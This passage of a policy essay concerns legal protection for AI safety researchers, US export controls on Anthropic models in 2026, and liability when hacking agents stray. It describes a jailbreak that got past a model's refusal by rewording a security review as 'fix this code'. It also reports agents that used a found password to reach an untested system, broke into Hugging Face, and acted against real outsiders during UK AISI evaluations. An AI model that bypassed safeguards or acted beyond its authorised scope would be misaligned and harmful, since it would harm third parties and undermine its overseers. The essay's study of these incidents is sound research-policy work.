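The second proposal would protect researchers more widely. The proposed Platform Accountability and Transparency Act contained a safe harbour for people who study social media. Klyman and colleagues wanted to extend it to generative AI platforms and have companies share basic data about their systems. A statute could bind a developer that refuses to make any promise, and a judge would decide whether the researcher had followed the rules. Klyman and colleagues did not draft this part, which left difficult questions open, including how quickly a researcher must report and whether a company could suspend the researcher during a dispute.

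Klyman and colleagues say that much of the academic research on jailbreaks comes from laboratories with direct connections to the companies, so the many published studies may not show that the current rules leave other researchers free to do such work. Longpre and colleagues had reported a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI made it easier to get into its access programmes. Neither group gave figures, but the complaint is believable because academics got permission far more often than independent researchers when Gamero-Garrido and colleagues sent requests to technology makers in 2017.

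### How the medical test would fare

The table below assumes that the researcher has no connection to the developer and that it suspends her after 50 questions.

| Proposal or policy | Who makes the promise | Does it cover the medical questions? | Who judges good faith? | What happens to her account? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues | Developers that adopt it | Yes, and the jailbreaks too | An independent reviewer if possible, or a court if someone sues | She can appeal, and gets it back if she acted in good faith |
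| Klyman and colleagues | Congress | Probably, under the wider safe harbour | Presumably a court | Depends on the wording of the law |
| HackerOne | Customers that choose it | Yes, if the programme lists the chatbot | Both sides together, guided by best practices | No promise to restore it |
| OpenAI's Bugcrowd policy | OpenAI | Apparently, as "model issues research" | OpenAI, under its published rules | An appeal was available in 2024 |
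| Anthropic's disclosure policy | Anthropic | Probably not, since it concerns security flaws | Anthropic alone, with a presumption in her favour | Longpre and colleagues found no appeal in 2024 |
| Anthropic's jailbreak programme | Anthropic, to approved applicants | No, only its biological questions | Anthropic | Approved testers get separate free access |

A researcher who breaks the rules loses the safe harbour's protection but does not automatically become liable. The developer would still have to prove a breach of contract or a violation of the CFAA. Someone who breaks Anthropic's non-disclosure agreement is in a worse position, because she has signed a separate contract.

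If the developer breaks its promise, the researcher could show a judge the written authorisation, which should defeat most claims that she entered the system without permission. A wrongful suspension is harder to reverse, since few people would hire a lawyer to recover a subscription. Longpre and colleagues rely largely on publicity, arguing that if companies had to explain their decisions, other researchers could put pressure on those that treated someone unfairly.

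The second account, which she opened after the suspension, remains the weakest point in her case. OpenAI's safety bounty accepts reports of ways to evade its bans, so by signing up with another email address and bank card she has arguably found a flaw that the company wants reported. Reporting it would be risky, because she would be admitting that she evaded a ban. The 2024 proposal would let her appeal instead, but an appeal that takes 30 days can spoil the study even if she wins. The developer may have updated the chatbot in the meantime, so that her first 50 answers came from one model and the other 250 from another. Longpre and colleagues note that researchers often need continued access to a model that does not change. For a test of rare failures, a developer would have to reopen the account and keep the old version available until she had finished.

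## Export controls and testing carried out by AI agents

A developer's promise to keep an account open gives researchers little protection if the government makes the developer switch the model off. In June 2026 the US government did this to two models that many security researchers wanted to use to find and fix flaws. Researchers who keep their access also face the risk that an agent that can break into computers may break into one they never meant it to touch.

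### How export controls reached security tools

Governments restrict exports of "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. In the United States, the Commerce Department can require a licence to send a controlled item abroad. Letting a foreign national use controlled technology inside the country can also count as an export, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains. An American company might therefore need a licence to let a Polish engineer in Ohio use a controlled program. The department can also notify a company privately in writing that a particular activity now needs a licence. According to the law and policy journal Just Security, it has done this fairly regularly for sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China.

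Many countries coordinate their export control lists through the Wassenaar Arrangement, and each applies the lists through its own law. In 2013 the members added "intrusion software", which roughly means software that gets past a device's defences to take data or change what the device does. When the US Commerce Department proposed American rules in 2015, researchers realised that the definitions were broad enough to include their everyday tools. Researchers often write a short program to prove that a flaw exists. Under the proposal, an American researcher might have needed a licence to send that program to a manufacturer in Germany.

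Companies including Google and Facebook objected that the controls would hamper bug bounties, the sharing of information about threats, and penetration testing, in which a company hires people to attack its systems. The government did not adopt the proposal as written, according to *Policy Pulse*, and negotiators later added exemptions for vulnerability disclosure and for incident response, the work of containing an attack and repairing the damage. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, worked with the US government on the new wording, which took about four years to achieve.

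### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which went to fewer customers and lacks some of its safeguards. Within days, Amazon's researchers found prompts that got Fable 5 to identify vulnerabilities it should not have disclosed. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other officials about it, according to Hindustan Times' *The Hacker Sent by Anthropic to Calm the Government's Nerves*. Officials told Anthropic to take the models down that day or face a ban on foreign users. A source close to Anthropic said the company had 90 minutes to decide and no details of the risk.

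Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the order shortly after five that afternoon. He told Anthropic to suspend exports of both models to every country and to all foreign nationals, wherever they were. His reason, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), was that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy them. David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, argued in a statement reproduced in the blog post *Anthropic 13 June 2026* (2026) that Fable was Mythos with guardrails, so if the guardrails failed, the wrong people would have Mythos. He added that Anthropic itself had promoted the idea that Mythos was a cyberweapon.

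Anthropic switched both models off for all customers because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it disputed the government's reasons. It said officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix any flaws. It also said the technique had found a few minor, known flaws that other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic thought that applying this standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases.

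Moussouris assessed the unpublished research paper behind the order at Anthropic's request. She wrote that the researchers had given the models open-source code with known flaws and new code with planted flaws, according to iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*. Fable refused to review the code for security issues, so the researchers asked it to "fix this code". Her account supports Anthropic's, but Anthropic chose her to read the paper, and few other outsiders have been able to check it.

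Anthropic was probably right that no developer could meet a standard of perfect resistance. By the end of 2025, UK AISI had bypassed the safeguards of every system it had tested. But this doesn't fully answer Sacks, because the more dangerous a model is, the more it matters that its safeguards can be bypassed, even if every other model's can be too. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable before its release and approved it. If so, cooperating with government testers did little to protect the company or its customers when the government suddenly changed its mind.

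### The researchers' open letter

On 14 June, more than 80 security executives and experts, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, asked Lutnick and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, to lift the restrictions. The number of signatories later passed 100. They argued that models like Mythos were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", according to SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access*. They wrote that the jailbreak had only enabled code review, and that people could get similar help from GPT-5.5, Anthropic's older models or Kimi 2.7, an open-source Chinese model.

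AI Village, which had run the DEF CON challenges, helped draft the letter. In *On Fable and Export Controls* (2026), the group accepted that governments may regulate AI companies but thought this order did more harm than good. Attackers were exploiting newly reported flaws faster and faster. Many independent developers relied on AI to keep up, and many of them were not American.

These two arguments are in tension. If Kimi and GPT-5.5 were nearly as good as Fable, defenders could switch to them with little loss, but if defenders badly needed Fable, attackers presumably wanted it too. The signatories could reply that the jailbreak unlocked only ordinary abilities, while legitimate users lost everything else the model did well. That reply is sound if the jailbreak was as narrow as Anthropic and Moussouris described.

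The episode may also discourage people from reporting jailbreaks. Within days, Amazon's warning led to a shutdown that affected every customer. A researcher who uses a model to repair her own software might hesitate to tell officials about a flaw in its safeguards.

### Who could use the models for defence

On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again. DW (2026) reported that Anthropic described them as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Anthropic restored access the next day, according to its post *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

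| Dates | Who had Fable 5 | Who had Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | The public | Selected organisations |
| 12 to 26 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 to 30 June | No customers | More than 100 approved US organisations |
| From 1 July | The public | Selected organisations |

The partial release let a foreign engineer at an approved company use Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, because Lutnick's permission covered the listed organisations' foreign employees. An American who maintained an open-source program at home still could not use Fable, even though the order was aimed at foreigners. The list was secret, and Lutnick reserved the right to change it "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On its face, the original order also shut out UK AISI, a foreign government body that had just helped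 to test Fable's safeguards.

Anthropic worked with officials for two weeks to get the controls lifted. It then promised to give the government future models to test before release, and to work with companies including Amazon, Microsoft and Google to develop a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks, according to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). A scale would have been useful on 12 June, when the company and the government disagreed about whether a jailbreak mattered. But it would not limit the government's power to act. In August the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), from Senator Schiff's office, warned that customers would avoid American models if officials could restrict them without notice under unpublished requirements.

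### Doubts about the legal authority

Export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' remote use of American software, such as hosted models. Lawfare notes that the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to extend the controls to such use, which would have been unnecessary if they plainly covered it already. The government has a better argument that the controls cover some of the models' answers. Export rules apply to information needed to develop or use controlled items, including equipment and software for cyberattacks, and a model's answer might contain such information. But whether that would justify banning all foreign use depends on how well the model's filters work.

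Lutnick relied partly on a power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to impose interim controls on emerging technology. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power. Lutnick also cited a rule about military intelligence users from certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Harvard Law Review found this odd, since he had banned all foreign nationals and had not explained which military uses the models made possible. Anthropic complied, and the restrictions ended before a court had much time to consider these issues. Another developer could therefore receive a similar order while the same legal doubts remain.

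### How far the Wassenaar comparison holds

*Policy Pulse* compared the two episodes on 27 June, when Fable was still unavailable. In both, officials controlled something that attackers and defenders both use, and security specialists complained that the controls would hurt defenders. Moussouris took part both times. The newsletter concluded that researchers should fight early and in public for an exemption.

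The comparison is weaker on procedure. In 2015 the Commerce Department published a proposal that people could object to before it took effect, but the 2026 order took effect before anyone could object. The Wassenaar exemptions also protect activities, so any freelancer who reports a flaw abroad can rely on them, whereas Lutnick's June letter protected only the organisations on his list. No rule has been published, and researchers outside the list had no way to apply for protection.

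An exemption for defensive work would also be harder to write for a model. When a researcher sends proof of a flaw to the manufacturer, officials can infer her purpose from the recipient. When someone asks a model to fix a file of code, the model's developer may not know whether he wants to repair the flaws or exploit them. Moussouris argues that this request is fundamentally defensive and that nobody can cleanly isolate it. She may well be right, but then officials cannot easily isolate the offensive use either, and an exemption for people who say they are defending would cover nearly everyone. The Wassenaar experience therefore supports open rulemaking more than any particular exemption. Even without an exemption, the government could have published the level of ability that triggers controls and given developers a way to appeal.

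It is also unclear whether the researchers won this time. Lutnick credited Anthropic's cooperation. Anthropic gave the government earlier access to its models in return, but did not obtain a right for independent testers to use them.

### When an agent leaves the agreed scope

Suppose the invoicing company's disclosure policy lets outsiders test its website, and a researcher tells an AI agent to look for flaws there. While she is away, the agent finds a password in a stray file and uses it to log in to a payment processor that works for the company but never agreed to be tested. If the researcher had typed in the password herself, she would be at serious legal risk under the CFAA.

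A court would have to decide whether she accessed the processor's computer at all. The Ninth Circuit's ruling for Perplexity suggests that she did, because the CFAA applies to "whoever" accesses a computer and the judges held that the shopping assistant was "a tool, not a person". *Policy Pulse* concluded that using a tool does not make unauthorized access lawful.

The ruling depended heavily on how the assistant worked. The assistant took screenshots of the customer's browser and sent them to Perplexity's servers, which returned instructions on where to click. Only the customer's browser communicated with Amazon. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) warns that a court might decide differently about a system that contacts other people's computers directly from the developer's servers. If the researcher's agent runs this way, its developer may have accessed the payment processor too. The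 researcher also never asked the agent to log in to the processor, whereas Amazon's customers had asked the assistant to shop for them.

### Whether she intended it

The researcher's better defence is that she did not intend the access. The Justice Department tells prosecutors that they must be ready to prove the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. A researcher who told the agent to stay on one website, and was away when it went to another, did not know those facts. Her defence weakens if she comes back, reads the log and lets the agent continue.

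In October 2026, lawyers were arguing about how the law applies to hacking by AI agents, mostly because of large accidents. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor, told a Senate hearing that if "OpenAI employee" replaced "AI agent" in the reports on the incident, they would read like an indictment with a confession. But nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to do it. Leonard Bailey, the former prosecutor who helped write the policy on good-faith research, said he would not turn to the CFAA as it stands for such cases (Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*).

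Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, disagreed. He thought that only the first company to have such an accident could claim ignorance, because after several accidents everyone knows what agents can do. His argument is persuasive about carelessness but less so about intent, because someone can know that agents sometimes stray without knowing that one is logging in to a particular payment processor. It would be stronger against a researcher whose own agent had done the same thing the day before.

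Judges are also supposed to resolve real doubts about a criminal law in the defendant's favour. The Ninth Circuit relied on this principle because it worried that Amazon's theory could make ordinary people criminals for using an AI browser. The same worry would probably help a researcher who took precautions.

The researcher could still have to pay damages for negligence, which requires carelessness and is easier to prove than intent. The Ninth Circuit left such claims open, as McCarthy noted in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026). Eric Goldman, who published McCarthy's analysis on his blog, asked where the ruling left users, since Amazon might now pursue them instead. Amazon can still enforce its terms of service against users, but the payment processor has no contract with the researcher unless she is also its customer, so she would probably face a negligence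 claim.

### The British government's accident

Governments that test agents have the same difficulty. On 28 July 2026, UK AISI discovered that agents in one of its own cyber evaluations had acted against real people and organisations on the internet in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, a volunteer's caution did more to prevent harm than any technical barrier. Staff contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, and the institute has found no evidence of real-world harm, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026).

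UK AISI had given the agents internet access, so they did not escape from a sealed environment. It had also switched off the developers' filters, and it did both to measure what the models could do at their most capable. The institute had not specifically told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible by permitted means. UK AISI could authorise attacks on its own simulated network, and Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to the testing of their models, but none of them could give permission for the strangers the agents contacted. The institute told GitHub, where much of the activity took place, and other affected parties before publishing its report.

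The report makes it harder for the next tester to claim that an incident was unforeseeable. If she ran a similar test 20 times, with the same 8.2% chance of an incident each time, she would have about an 82% chance of at least one (1 − 0.918²⁰). The real odds could be very different, because most of the reported incidents involved one model in unusually permissive conditions, and some agents reused what earlier ones had left behind. But she could no longer reasonably assume that the risk was negligible.

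### Should a safe harbour cover accidents?

The invoicing company can promise not to sue if an agent enters the wrong part of its network, but only legislators could stop the payment processor from suing. The Justice Department's charging policy may already protect a careful researcher from prosecution under the CFAA, but Latvia's draft law probably would not protect her if the agent endangered a system.

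Supporters of wider protection can argue that nobody fully controls these agents, and that tests are often meant to find out how they misbehave. If researchers lost all protection after one accident, careful people would avoid the most capable agents while criminals kept using them. Researchers who had an accident would also have a reason to delete the logs and say nothing. UK AISI could notify the people affected partly because it did not face the financial risk that an individual researcher would. *Policy Pulse* pointed out that nobody has a settled duty to notify an outsider targeted by a test agent, and a safe harbour could create one by protecting only those who report promptly.

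People affected by these tests can reasonably object that they never agreed to take part, and that a tester who is immune from lawsuits has less reason to pay for containment. A broad exemption would also protect the largest AI companies, which could describe most of their recent accidents as research. *Bring On the AI Lawsuits* (Uren, 2026) reports that Bessent told a House committee in September 2026 that the best way to guarantee safety was to make developers "liable for what they build and generate", and complained that they were asking for liability shields instead. A safe harbour written for freelancers could unintentionally give these companies such a shield.

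Legislators could avoid most of this by protecting careful testers from prosecution while leaving them liable for the damage. The researcher would not go to prison for her agent's login, but she would pay the processor's reasonable costs of investigating it. This is fair to the processor, but a bill of a few thousand dollars would hurt a freelancer far more than it would hurt OpenAI, and the risk of one would still deter some researchers.

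They would also have to define what counts as careful. UK AISI now plans to limit which internet addresses its test agents can reach, to watch evaluations as they run, and to assume that an agent may try to exceed its instructions. A freelancer could take the first precaution with little more than a firewall rule that blocks every address except the invoicing site, which would have stopped her agent from reaching the processor. She could take the second by watching the agent while it works. But a list of precautions in a statute would soon be out of date. UK AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models, and admits that it did not revisit that judgement soon enough as the models improved.
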